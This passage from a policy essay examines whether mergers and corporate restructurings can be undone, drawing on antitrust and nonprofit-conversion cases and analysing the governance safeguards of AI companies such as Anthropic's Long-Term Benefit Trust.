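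The shares, the founders and the product all went back, and Meta recovered roughly what it had spent, but the reversal was incomplete. Manus deleted some of the user data created on or after the day of the purchase and gave the affected customers less than two weeks to save copies. Meta's staff also had about five months to learn how Manus built its product, and an order can't remove whatever they learned.

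Several features made Manus easy to separate. It had kept selling subscriptions through its own app and website, as Fortune reported when Meta announced the deal. Its product had relied heavily on models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude, so there was no large jointly trained model to divide. The order came only four months after the purchase. China also had influence over the companies whose cooperation it needed. Tencent and HSG do much of their business there, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. A foreign regulator without that influence might have issued the same order without effect.

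China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls the outcome a rare unwinding of a high-profile cross-border technology deal. The unwinding is strong evidence that a determined government can return an AI company to its former owners, at least when it acts within months. It is weaker evidence about reversals in the public interest, because nobody had to restore a charity's control or a safety power.

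### FTC v. Meta

Meta kept two much larger acquisitions. It bought Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 employees, for about $1 billion in 2012, and the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion in 2014. The FTC reviewed the Instagram deal at the time and let it close. In December 2020, the FTC sued to make Meta sell both, arguing that the company had bought them to protect a monopoly in social networking between friends and family.

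The trial took place in spring 2025, and on 18 November Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the ruling, because the law it sued under allows an injunction only against a present or imminent violation. Boasberg found that people had come to use Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos, much as they use TikTok and YouTube. He counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors and concluded that Meta didn't have a monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

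The court never had to decide whether Meta could separate Instagram and WhatsApp from the rest of its business, so supporters of divestiture can say that the case failed on the facts about competition and left the remedy untested. But the passage of time still hurt the FTC badly. No statute of limitations blocked its suit, yet by the time of the ruling TikTok had changed the market that the FTC needed to describe, and the agency's evidence was out of date.

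More than forty states sued Meta over the same purchases in 2020, but they did worse. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that they had waited too long and did not share the federal government's exemption from laches. The ruling concerned federal antitrust law, so a state attorney general enforcing the state's own charity law may be in a better position, but can't safely assume that laches doesn't apply to public officials.

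### Blue Cross of California

The conversion of Blue Cross of California is closer to what has happened at AI companies, because a nonprofit moved its business into a company with outside investors. In the early 1990s Blue Cross, a health insurer, transferred most of its operations to a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and in 1993 it sold about a fifth of WellPoint's shares to the public. The state regulator at first required no large payment to charity, since the nonprofit parent still existed and owned the remaining shares.

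Consumer groups and state legislators objected that a charity's assets must stay in charitable use, and that Blue Cross had built its business over decades as a nonprofit with tax advantages. The regulator changed its position, and in 1996 a settlement put the value of the old nonprofit, about $3 billion, into two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Both still make grants to improve health care in the state.

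The settlement shows that officials can recover a very large sum three years after a company sells shares to the public, but it did not bring back the nonprofit insurer. WellPoint remained a for-profit company and is now part of Elevance Health, one of the largest insurers in the United States. The foundations can pay for clinics, but they have no say in what the insurer charges or which treatments it covers.

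Officials could in principle have restored the nonprofit, because the parent still owned about 80% of WellPoint and could have bought out the public shareholders. That would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars and left the state with an insurer whose managers wanted to run a for-profit company. An endowment was easier to agree on. The case is a fair example for those who think irreversibility is a choice, though the officials had sensible reasons for choosing as they did.

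### Could a court separate an AI laboratory?

In nearly all the successful cases, the reversal was enforced by a public authority that could penalise a company for refusing. The exception is JELD-WEN, where the claimant's own business was at stake. In each case, the part being separated, such as a factory, an app or a medical practice, could also operate on its own or almost on its own. Someone was also ready to take it, whether a competitor, the former investors or, in Grail's case, the acquirer's own shareholders.

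Government agencies can seek to undo the purchase of an AI laboratory in merger and foreign-investment cases, but finding a new owner for it would be harder. Very few buyers could afford a laboratory worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and most of them are large technology companies whose purchase would raise its own competition concerns. A spin-off like Grail's avoids the need for a buyer, but the separated laboratory would still need billions of dollars a year for computing.

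An AI company's assets are also harder to separate than a factory. The most important are its researchers. A court can't order them to work for a particular employer, but it can stop the former owner from enforcing contracts that keep them from leaving, or temporarily bar it from rehiring them. The Idaho doctors and the Manus founders show that a divestiture can work when people are willing to move, but researchers who hold valuable shares in the merged company may prefer to stay.

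Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned in training, are files, so they are easy to hand over. The former owner can just as easily keep a copy, and an outsider would struggle to prove that it had deleted every one. If the two laboratories have trained a model together, nobody can separate one side's weights from the other's. A court could give each side a copy, which would let both keep working but wouldn't restore the position before the merger. After a lawsuit as long as JELD-WEN's, the original models would be worth very little.

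Computing contracts can move to a new owner if the supplier agrees, but it may have reasons to refuse, particularly if it also owns part of the merged company. A court could make the former owner provide computing capacity during a transition, much as Meta's agreement with Shutterstock let Giphy keep a customer. These difficulties are reasons for an early hold-separate order, which would keep the companies' researchers, training runs and contracts separate while the authorities decide.

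Restoring a structural commitment usually wouldn't require dividing a business, since a court could return a nonprofit's votes and leave the staff, weights and computers where they were. The du Pont order, which changed who held the shares, is therefore a better comparison than the JELD-WEN order, which divided a business.

The legal tools are much weaker when a company changes its own structure. Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies to acquisitions that may reduce competition, and a company can restructure without affecting competition at all. Foreign-investment law applies only if a foreign owner is involved. That leaves charity and company law, and neither clearly favors undoing the deal. When California officials used their powers over a nonprofit in the Blue Cross case, they settled for its money instead of undoing the deal.

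## The view that the decision must come before closing

Some people accept that a court can undo a completed deal but think it unwise to rely on that. Blocking a deal before it closes leaves everyone where they are, while undoing it five years later may mean finding a buyer for a factory, splitting up a set of patient records and taking back shares that investors have paid for. They think companies should have to announce a deal in advance and wait for an answer, and that officials should refuse it if they have serious doubts.

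### Why Congress required notice of mergers

US authorities once enforced merger law almost entirely after deals had closed. The FTC started a notice programme in 1969 but had no power to make companies wait while it investigated. Many companies closed their deals before the government knew about them or could prepare a case, and officials called these "midnight mergers".

Baer (1996), who then ran the FTC's competition bureau, said in a speech that the government challenged 167 mergers between 1956 and 1971 but asked for a preliminary injunction in only 50. He inferred that the government had discovered close to 70% of the problem mergers too late to ask for one, though it may also have thought that some requests would fail. Once a deal had closed, the buyer kept the profits for as long as the case lasted, so it gained from delay. El Paso Natural Gas, whose case took 17 years, made an estimated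 $10 million for each year it kept the pipeline company it had unlawfully bought. Ten of those years came after the Supreme Court had ordered it to divest "without delay".

The government won about 90% of its merger cases in roughly this period, but winning often achieved little. Kenneth Elzinga, a professor who studied the remedies, rated 90% of them unsuccessful or deficient. He counted only four successes. In three, the government had stopped the merger before it closed, and in the fourth, the buyer had acquired only stock.

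Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act to give the antitrust agencies time to act before a merger closed. It became law on 30 September 1976, but its notice provisions were not due to take effect for another 150 days. On 1 October, the takeover lawyer Martin Lipton pointed out the gap in a memo to his clients, writing, "Now is the time to act on any contemplated deals" (Lipton, 1976). The FTC did not start the notice programme until 1978.

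### How notice and waiting periods work

In 2026 the Act applies to most deals worth more than $133.9 million. Some deals between smaller companies are exempt up to $535.5 million, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced* (2026). Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026) lists fees that start at $35,000 and reach $2.46 million for the largest deals.

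The buyer and seller usually both file forms with the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may close the deal. Either agency can instead issue a second request, which demands more documents and data. The companies then can't close until 30 days after both have substantially complied, so they have a reason to answer quickly. To stop the deal, the agency has to persuade a court to issue a preliminary injunction.

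Companies reported 2,006 transactions in the year to September 2025, and the agencies issued only 41 second requests, according to the FTC and Justice Department's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The agencies took enforcement action against 18 deals, including two that the companies weren't required to report. In four cases the companies abandoned the deal before the agencies sued, and in another four they changed it to meet the Justice Department's concerns.

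When the FTC objects to a merger, the companies most often abandon it. The FTC's *Appendix of Competition Enforcement Actions* (2025) covers 67 merger actions between June 2021 and January 2025. Companies abandoned 43 of the deals, 30 of them before the FTC had filed a complaint, while courts granted only five preliminary injunctions and denied two. Companies that abandon a planned deal lose their fees and some time, but those that have already closed have much more to lose and a stronger reason to fight. Ginensky (2012), in *Investigating Consummated Mergers*, reports that four of the nine challenges to completed mergers between March 2009 and March 2012 ended in litigation, compared with six of the 39 challenges to planned ones.

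Even a regulator that blocks a merger before it closes can be too late to stop a related one. In August 2025 the FTC sued to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, which was developing a replacement heart valve. A court issued an injunction and the companies abandoned the deal. But according to the FTC's complaint, Edwards had closed its purchase of JC Medical, another developer of such valves, a day before it signed the JenaValve agreement.

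If a deal closes before officials have finished their work, a hold-separate order or agreement, like the one Ottobock signed, can preserve some of the advantages of early review. It keeps a later divestiture practical, and it makes delay less profitable because the buyer can't yet combine the two businesses. But employees and customers may still leave a business if they don't know who will own it next year.

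### Kwoka and Valletti's study of completed mergers

In *Confronting Consummated Mergers*, the economists Kwoka and Valletti (2025) provide the best recent evidence on late remedies. They collected all 48 enforcement actions that the US agencies took against completed mergers from 2001 to 2023. For each, they recorded what prompted the agency to act and which remedy it used, then checked whether the divested assets were still in the market some years later.

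Only two cases ended with a structural remedy alone, such as a divestiture. Most combined a structural remedy with a behavioural one, a promise about future conduct such as continuing to supply a rival. Agencies that had waited longer were more likely to accept promises alone. Kwoka and Valletti reported in a summary for Oxford University's law faculty blog that in 44% of cases, the divested assets were no longer in the market after two to four years.

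The 44% may be a share of all 48 mergers or only of those with a divestiture, and neither the summary nor the paper's abstract makes clear which. The abstract refers to 48 mergers and puts survival at "barely half of cases", which suggests a share of all 48, or about 21 failures. But cases that ended in promises alone had no divested assets to follow. If the figure excludes them, there were fewer failures, though the failure rate for divestitures is still 44%.

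The remaining 56% were not necessarily successes. A divested factory can stay open without competing hard enough to lower prices, and Kwoka and Valletti could not assess whether the surviving assets had restored competition. On the other hand, the 44% figure may include businesses that would have closed under any owner. The sample also contains only mergers that an agency challenged, which may have been unusually harmful or hard to fix.

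Divested assets were more likely to survive when the agency acted quickly, when the companies had notified it of the merger in advance, and when the new owner was an independent company rather than a startup or the original owner. With so few cases, these patterns are hard to interpret. For example, agencies may act faster when a merger is simple, and simple mergers are probably easier to undo.

In an earlier paper, *Unscrambling the eggs*, the two economists argued that many firms had been broken up successfully, most often by their own managers. They are not opposed to break-ups, but their later results make them more cautious about what an agency can achieve against a company's wishes.

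Early review can run into the same difficulty if officials approve a deal on condition that the companies sell some of their assets. Dong, Koh and colleagues (2026) followed US supermarkets that changed hands through merger divestitures. Sales fell, and employment at these stores dropped by an average of 31% over five years because many closed and the rest shrank. Refusing a deal outright avoids this risk, since nobody has to build a new competitor from assets the companies sell off.

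### Early prediction and late knowledge

Officials who decide before a deal closes have to predict its effects. If they wait, they can see the effects, but by then a remedy costs more and may not work. Kwoka and Valletti built an economic model of this choice.

Suppose a deal has a 70% chance of being harmless, in which case it is worth 20 to the public, and a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it costs the public 100. Refusing it is worth 0. If officials could always undo a harmful deal free of charge, they should approve it and see what happens:

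0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 14

Now suppose that undoing the deal costs 10 and works only half the time. A harmful deal then costs 10 for the attempt and, on average, another 50 for the harm that remains:

0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × (10 + 50) = −4

Officials should now refuse the same deal, even though it is still more likely than not to be harmless. The table gives the value of approving it under four assumptions.

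| If the deal proves harmful | Value of approving it |
|---|---|
| Officials can always undo it, at no cost | 14 |
| Undoing it costs 10 and always works | 11 |
| Undoing it costs 10 and works half the time | −4 |
| Nobody can undo it | −16 |

When an attempt costs 10, approval breaks even at a success rate of about 63%. The 56% survival rate in Kwoka and Valletti's study would fall short even if every surviving business had fully restored competition. The comparison is only suggestive, because the example's gains and losses are arbitrary.

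The example also overstates the benefit of late action, since it assumes that a successful remedy prevents all the harm. In practice, the public suffers some of it while the case goes on. If a quarter of the harm has already happened by the time officials undo the deal, the break-even success rate rises to about 84%.

On the same numbers, officials who can't undo a deal at all should approve it only if the chance of harm is below about 17%. A remedy that costs 10 and works half the time raises that limit to 25%. Kwoka and Valletti likewise conclude from their model that agencies should block more mergers in advance where break-ups are too difficult and promises don't work.

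A refusal also leaves more options open. The companies can come back with better terms or evidence, while officials who approve a deal by mistake may be unable to undo it. This matters most when the possible harm is large and hard to measure, as with the loss of a charity's safety veto.

### Maryland's refusal of the CareFirst conversion

A deal can pass a competition review and still end a charity's control of its business, so someone else has to examine the loss of control. Maryland had a law that provided for such a review of nonprofit health insurers, and in 2003 the state's insurance commissioner used it to refuse a conversion.

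CareFirst ran the nonprofit Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and the Washington, D.C., area. In November 2001 it announced that it would become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint, the insurer that had grown out of Blue Cross of California. WellPoint first offered $1.3 billion in cash and stock, then $1.37 billion in cash. The money would go to charitable foundations.

Maryland's law made refusal the default, and the commissioner could approve the conversion only if he found it in the public interest. He could not do so unless the companies had taken appropriate steps to protect the value of the charity's assets and to ensure that its directors and executives received nothing from the deal except pay for continued work. He also had to consider whether the board had been diligent and whether health care would remain affordable.

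The commissioner, Steven Larsen, took almost fourteen months to decide. His office held fifteen days of evidentiary hearings, obtained ten expert reports and reviewed more than 85,000 pages of documents, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003). CareFirst's mission under its charter was to provide insurance at "minimum cost and expense", but Larsen found that the directors had barely discussed what giving up nonprofit status would mean. Their advisers had told them that CareFirst couldn't remain viable as it was, but the investment firm Blackstone concluded that CareFirst could pay for the investment it needed, apart from acquisitions. Larsen also found that the original executive pay plan "clearly and blatantly" broke the rule against private gain, and that the auction "seemed designed to end in a tie".

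The price was also a problem. Independent valuations put CareFirst at $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion, according to a Maryland General Assembly legislative note, so the public stood to lose at least $330 million. Larsen refused the application on 5 March 2003. In a statement quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Maryland Rejects CareFirst-WellPoint Deal* (2003), he said the board had "completely failed to recognize the mission of CareFirst as a nonprofit company". The following month, ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Gives Up on CareFirst Deal* (2003) reported that WellPoint had decided not to appeal.

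The refusal alone would have left the same directors free to try again. State legislators therefore passed a law that endorsed Larsen's decision and ordered the replacement of ten board members by December, according to the text published by the Maryland General Assembly. They also imposed a five-year moratorium on conversion, according to American Medical News (2006). Delaware's insurance commissioner went further and in 2004 ordered the Delaware plan to separate from CareFirst, though stopping the sale to WellPoint had not required this. The next commissioner put the order on hold while he studied its effects and confirmed it only in August 2006.

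California's officials acted late and recovered money for charity but not the nonprofit insurer. Maryland kept its nonprofit insurer but gave up a large new charitable endowment. Someone who cares mainly about money for clinics might prefer California's result, but Maryland's is clearly better for someone who wants to preserve nonprofit control.

*Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003), by the consumer group Community Catalyst, treats the refusal as an important precedent after nearly a decade of Blue Cross conversions. But the refusal depended on a law that made CareFirst apply for permission and show that the conversion served the public, and on Larsen having the staff and time to test its answers.

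### Objections to early review

Critics of early review argue that officials predict poorly. Steven Cernak, an antitrust lawyer writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2020), compares them to crystal-ball gazers. Supporters of later challenges accept part of this criticism. Competition Policy International's *A Proposal to Invigorate Ex Post Merger Policy* refers to a demonstrated gap between what officials predict and how competition turns out.

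Waiting doesn't remove the uncertainty, however. Charles River Associates' *Breaking up mergers after the fact* (2023) warns that the effects of an old merger are hard to separate from everything else that has changed in the market. Experts still disagree about whether Facebook's purchase of Instagram was harmful. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, considers the harm far from obvious even in hindsight. An FTC commissioner cited by Ginensky estimated that investigations of completed mergers also take twice as long on average as investigations of planned ones, partly because staff have no firm deadline.

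Stricter review could also block good deals. In the example above, the public loses 20 for each harmless deal that officials refuse. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023), in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, studied this risk in US consumer packaged goods. Mergers changed prices very little on average, but the effects varied widely. The agencies appeared to challenge only mergers they expected to raise prices by more than about 5% or 6%. Their model suggests that a stricter standard would stop more price-raising mergers while blocking few that lower prices. The main drawback would be a much heavier workload for the agencies. These results may not carry over to AI companies, whose deals are fewer and less alike than those in packaged goods.

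Advance review also burdens companies whose deals raise no objections. About 98% of the deals reported in 2025 drew no second request, but the companies still had to prepare forms, pay fees and wait. Cernak accepts this burden because companies get near-certainty in return. He opposes frequent challenges to deals that the agencies have already reviewed, since officials might then let a doubtful deal through and wait for better evidence. Competition Policy International disagrees, arguing that later challenges can correct the agencies' mistakes and noting that they are extremely rare for deals that went through advance review.

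The example supports keeping both powers. Suppose that early reviewers judge 80% of harmless deals and 80% of harmful ones correctly. Following their advice is worth 5.2 if nobody can undo a mistake, and 7.6 if officials can try to undo it at a cost of 10 and with a 50% chance of success. Both results are better than approving or refusing every deal. Cernak's concern about uncertainty is a reason to use the later power sparingly.

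The hardest objection to answer is that many deals never reach a reviewer. Congress raised the basic reporting threshold from $15 million to $50 million in 2001, and Ginensky links this to a rise in challenges to completed mergers. Large deals can also escape review. In 2018 the tobacco company Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35% of JUUL, an e-cigarette maker. Altria took non-voting shares, licensed its e-cigarette technology to JUUL and agreed not to compete with it. Cernak notes that none of this required a filing, although the companies filed a few weeks later to convert the shares into voting ones.

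A large technology company could use a similar approach with an AI laboratory by hiring most of its researchers and paying for a non-exclusive licence to its models. The laboratory would keep its shares and charter but have few people left to carry out its mission. The lower thresholds that Kwoka and Valletti recommend would catch more small purchases, but not necessarily an arrangement like this one. A rule would have to cover transfers of staff and technology as well as purchases of companies.

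A company that changes its own structure may have no merger to report. If a charity is involved, the charity's regulator may review the change first, as two attorneys general did with OpenAI's restructuring. If the commitment rests only on the company's charter or an agreement with its shareholders, the company may not have to notify any public official before dropping it.

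## The view that safety structures should be hard to change

When no official reviews a company's changes to its own structure, the only protection is whatever the company built in beforehand. Some people therefore want companies to make their safety commitments hard to undo while they still intend to keep them. They don't object to irreversibility itself. Because the law tends to protect whatever arrangement is already in place, they want a good one in place first.

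### Credible commitment

Economists call a promise credible if its maker will still have a reason to keep it when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed why even a well-meaning government struggles to make such promises. Suppose a government doesn't want houses built on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. People expect the government to consider the houses worth protecting once they exist, so they build them, and the government pays for the dams. Each of its decisions was sensible at the time, but it would have done better with a law against building there.

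An AI company has a similar problem when it promises to delay any model that fails a safety test. When a model fails, a rival may be about to release a better one, which would make the delay much harder to accept than it seemed when the company made the promise. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (republished by ABC News as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

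People can gain by giving up the power to break a promise. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied the English crown, which had often treated its lenders badly. In 1672, for example, Charles II stopped repaying much of what he owed. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and the king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and by the end of the 1690s lenders charged roughly half the 14% interest they had charged early in the decade. Sussman and Yafeh (2006) dispute part of this account because they found that borrowing costs stayed high for decades after 1688 and rose and fell with wars. New institutions alone may not have persuaded lenders quickly.

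The comparison with AI companies is imperfect. A lender knows when a payment hasn't arrived, but an outsider can't easily tell when a company has cut back its safety testing. Parliament also included people who had lent to the crown, whereas most of the people an unsafe model might harm have no vote at the company that makes it, so someone else has to act for them.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

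At Anthropic, that is the job of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company, which began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes how votes and money are divided among five classes of stock.

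| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors, among others | The remaining 49.9% on general matters |
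| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

Only classes A and N carry a right to profits. The trust has five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a trust that at first elected one of five directors and would later elect three. It now elects four of seven. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly through the directors they elect.

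According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for a designated one of its four seats, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the question to an employee vote. The trust therefore fully controls three seats, the founders' share fills three, and employees may decide who holds the seventh. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that role but exempts controlled companies such as Anthropic, which the trust controls.

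A vacancy can also remove a majority that exists on paper. A director chosen by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong). The trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted the others for about five months, although the trust could have ended this by filling the seat.

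The company's charter and the trust's own agreement govern changes to the trust's powers. Before the listing, the charter allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes of shareholders agreed. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described failsafe terms in the trust's agreement that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, with the required majority rising as the trust gained power. The critical post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not judge the trust without knowing the size of that majority. Four days before the October filing, a Wall Street Journal article republished as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

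The trust binds investors more firmly when ending it takes a larger majority. If two-thirds of the votes were enough, a few large holders might agree to end it after one unwelcome decision, while a 95% threshold would let a small minority protect it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes a structure that can be changed only if several groups agree.

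The founders' share, created with the listing, carries 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues, so the company can raise money without weakening the founders' control. The founders also keep that vote if they sell or give away nearly all their ordinary stock. If most of them can't agree on how to use it, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A stock. The share lapses after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). With three founders left, two could therefore direct a majority of the general vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

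After the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. An investor who won every open seat at one annual meeting would still have to wait for later elections to replace the other directors. The trust's share does not expire, so the trust should become more powerful as the founders leave.

### Commitments to safety and commitments to people

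Much of this structure binds Anthropic to particular people. The founders' share keeps power with seven named individuals and puts no conditions on how they use it. They would keep the same number of votes even if they decided to stop all safety research. The staggered board will protect whichever directors are in office, regardless of how careful they are.

The trust's powers outlast any trustee, so it depends less on particular individuals, but it still relies on people's judgment. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also found no explicit rule in the filing about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, has a committee with express authority to halt a release.

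Two provisions refer more directly to the mission. The first is the public benefit purpose, which directors would still have to weigh even if someone with no interest in the mission obtained the trust's share. However, the law requires only that they balance it against other interests, which leaves them wide discretion. The second, in the charter before the listing, required Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model, so that the trust had a chance to intervene through its directors. This right is modest, but it applies to a specific danger, and someone could check whether the company had complied.

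A supporter of entrenchment may see relying on people as a deliberate choice. Nobody in 2023 could have listed every safety decision Anthropic would face, and a trustee can respond to a danger that no rule covers. The drawback is that the commitment to safety can weaken while the structure remains intact.

### Leaving public benefit status

The public benefit purpose is also weaker because Delaware has made it easier to remove. When the state created the PBC in 2013, a company needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to give up the status. Ordinary companies needed 90% to adopt it, which was lowered to two-thirds in 2015. In 2020 legislators repealed both requirements, leaving the simple majority that Delaware requires for most charter changes.

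The change made the form more attractive to large companies, which struggle to win the votes of two-thirds of all outstanding shares because many small investors never vote. Veeva Systems, a publicly traded software company, became a PBC the following year. But legislators could have lowered the vote required to become a PBC and kept the higher one for leaving. A company can still set a higher threshold in its own charter, and whether it does is a fair test of how serious it is about the status.

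Under the default rule, Anthropic's founders could use their 50.1% to pass an amendment removing the public benefit purpose if the board proposed it, or to block such an amendment even if every other shareholder supported it. The trust elects most of the board, so in practice the purpose is safe as long as either the trust or the founders want to keep it.

Musk's AI company, xAI, registered in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. By May 2024 it had given up the status without announcing it, while Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. Most people learned of the change only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records. Delaware's rules didn't apply to xAI, so the 2020 amendment can't explain the change. Musk controlled the company, and no trust or charity had a vote. A higher voting threshold would have made no difference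 if he and his allies held enough shares to meet it.

### Takeovers and amoral drift

A company can also lose its purpose without anyone voting to remove it. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) describes how a takeover can cause this even when most shareholders care about the purpose. Suppose each of a company's many shareholders would give up $20 a share to keep its safety work going. A buyer who plans to end that work offers them $10 a share above the market price. If they voted on the offer as a group, they would refuse it. But one small shareholder's decision to sell hardly affects the outcome, so each of them may as well take the $10, and the buyer gets the company. Hart and Zingales call this tendency amoral drift.

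The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that Musk offered so much for Twitter in 2022 that its directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. A PBC's directors could have weighed other interests. Anthropic's structure goes further, because someone who bought every Class A share would hold only 49.9% of the general vote and would have no say over the trust's four seats. Supporters of entrenchment can fairly claim that it solves the problem of directors having to accept a high bid.

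Making a safety structure hard to change gives less protection against investors and employees who can apply pressure without votes. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) doubts that structures like those of OpenAI and Anthropic can prevent a drift towards profit. A laboratory depends on a few large investors and on employees who own its shares, and both can push it towards profit by threatening to withdraw their money or their work. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees and investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days.

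Similarly, a business partner without votes can still influence Anthropic if Anthropic can't train its next model without that partner. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock, but Anthropic needs computing from them. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the chip company Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with equipment and offers it financing, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in the listing.

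### When the wrong thing becomes permanent

Entrenching a rule is harmful if the rule is mistaken. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. If OpenAI had written a permanent ban on more capable text generators into its charter that spring, it could not have released ChatGPT. The technology has changed so much that few detailed safety rules from 2019 would still make sense.

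The usual reply to the objection that rules become outdated is to entrench the decision-maker and leave the detailed rules open to change. Anthropic did roughly this, and in its filing it explained some of its arrangements as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This answers the objection, but it makes the character of the decision-makers much more important.

Founders can change their minds, and they have a lot of money at stake. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion. *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) argues that the benefits of giving founders extra votes fade as their skills become outdated and their financial stake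 shrinks. It proposes that shares with extra votes expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. Anthropic's founders' share expires only when founders leave, so it could last for decades.

Investors often accept such terms because the companies do well. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that shares in technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years. But those figures measure returns to investors, not whether founders with extra votes keep expensive promises.

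The trustees' outlook can also drift, even though they own no shares. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees have since chosen their own colleagues, so a small change could pass from one group to the next. The current trustees include a former head of the US central bank, a physicist and the heads of a health charity and a national security institute. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. People with broad experience may resist pressure better than specialists, but they may also depend more on the company to tell them which risks are serious.

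The rules on enforcement add to this concern. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites the trust's lawyers, who explained that the company could enforce the trust agreement, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. Investors might therefore be able to sue trustees for going too far, while the public could not sue them for doing too little. Trustees who wanted to avoid lawsuits would have reason to side with investors.

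Supporters of the trust can answer that a drifting trustee is still better than none, because without the trust, stockholders would elect the whole board, and they have a direct interest in profit. That is a sound reason to prefer the trust to an ordinary board. But the trust's independence is hard to judge until it publicly blocks something important against investors' wishes, which it has not yet done.

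### The value of waiting

The argument for hard-to-change structures holds whether or not we trust anyone's character. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a piece of wild land. If nobody can restore the land afterwards, and people expect to learn more about its value, they should be slower to develop it than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests. Leaving the land wild keeps the choice open, which has a worth that economists call option value.

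Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty*. In their example, a factory costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building the factory today is worth $600 after subtracting its cost. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773, even though the owner gives up the first year's sale. So a profitable investment can still be a mistake if waiting would be more profitable.

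Removing a safeguard is like developing the land. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a safeguard is unnecessary, in which case removing it gains 20, and a 10% chance that it is needed, in which case removing it costs 100. Once it is gone, nobody can restore it. Keeping it forever is worth 0. Removing it today is worth:

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

If the company spends a year and 5 on finding out whether the safeguard is needed, and removes it only if it isn't, the result is better:

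0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13

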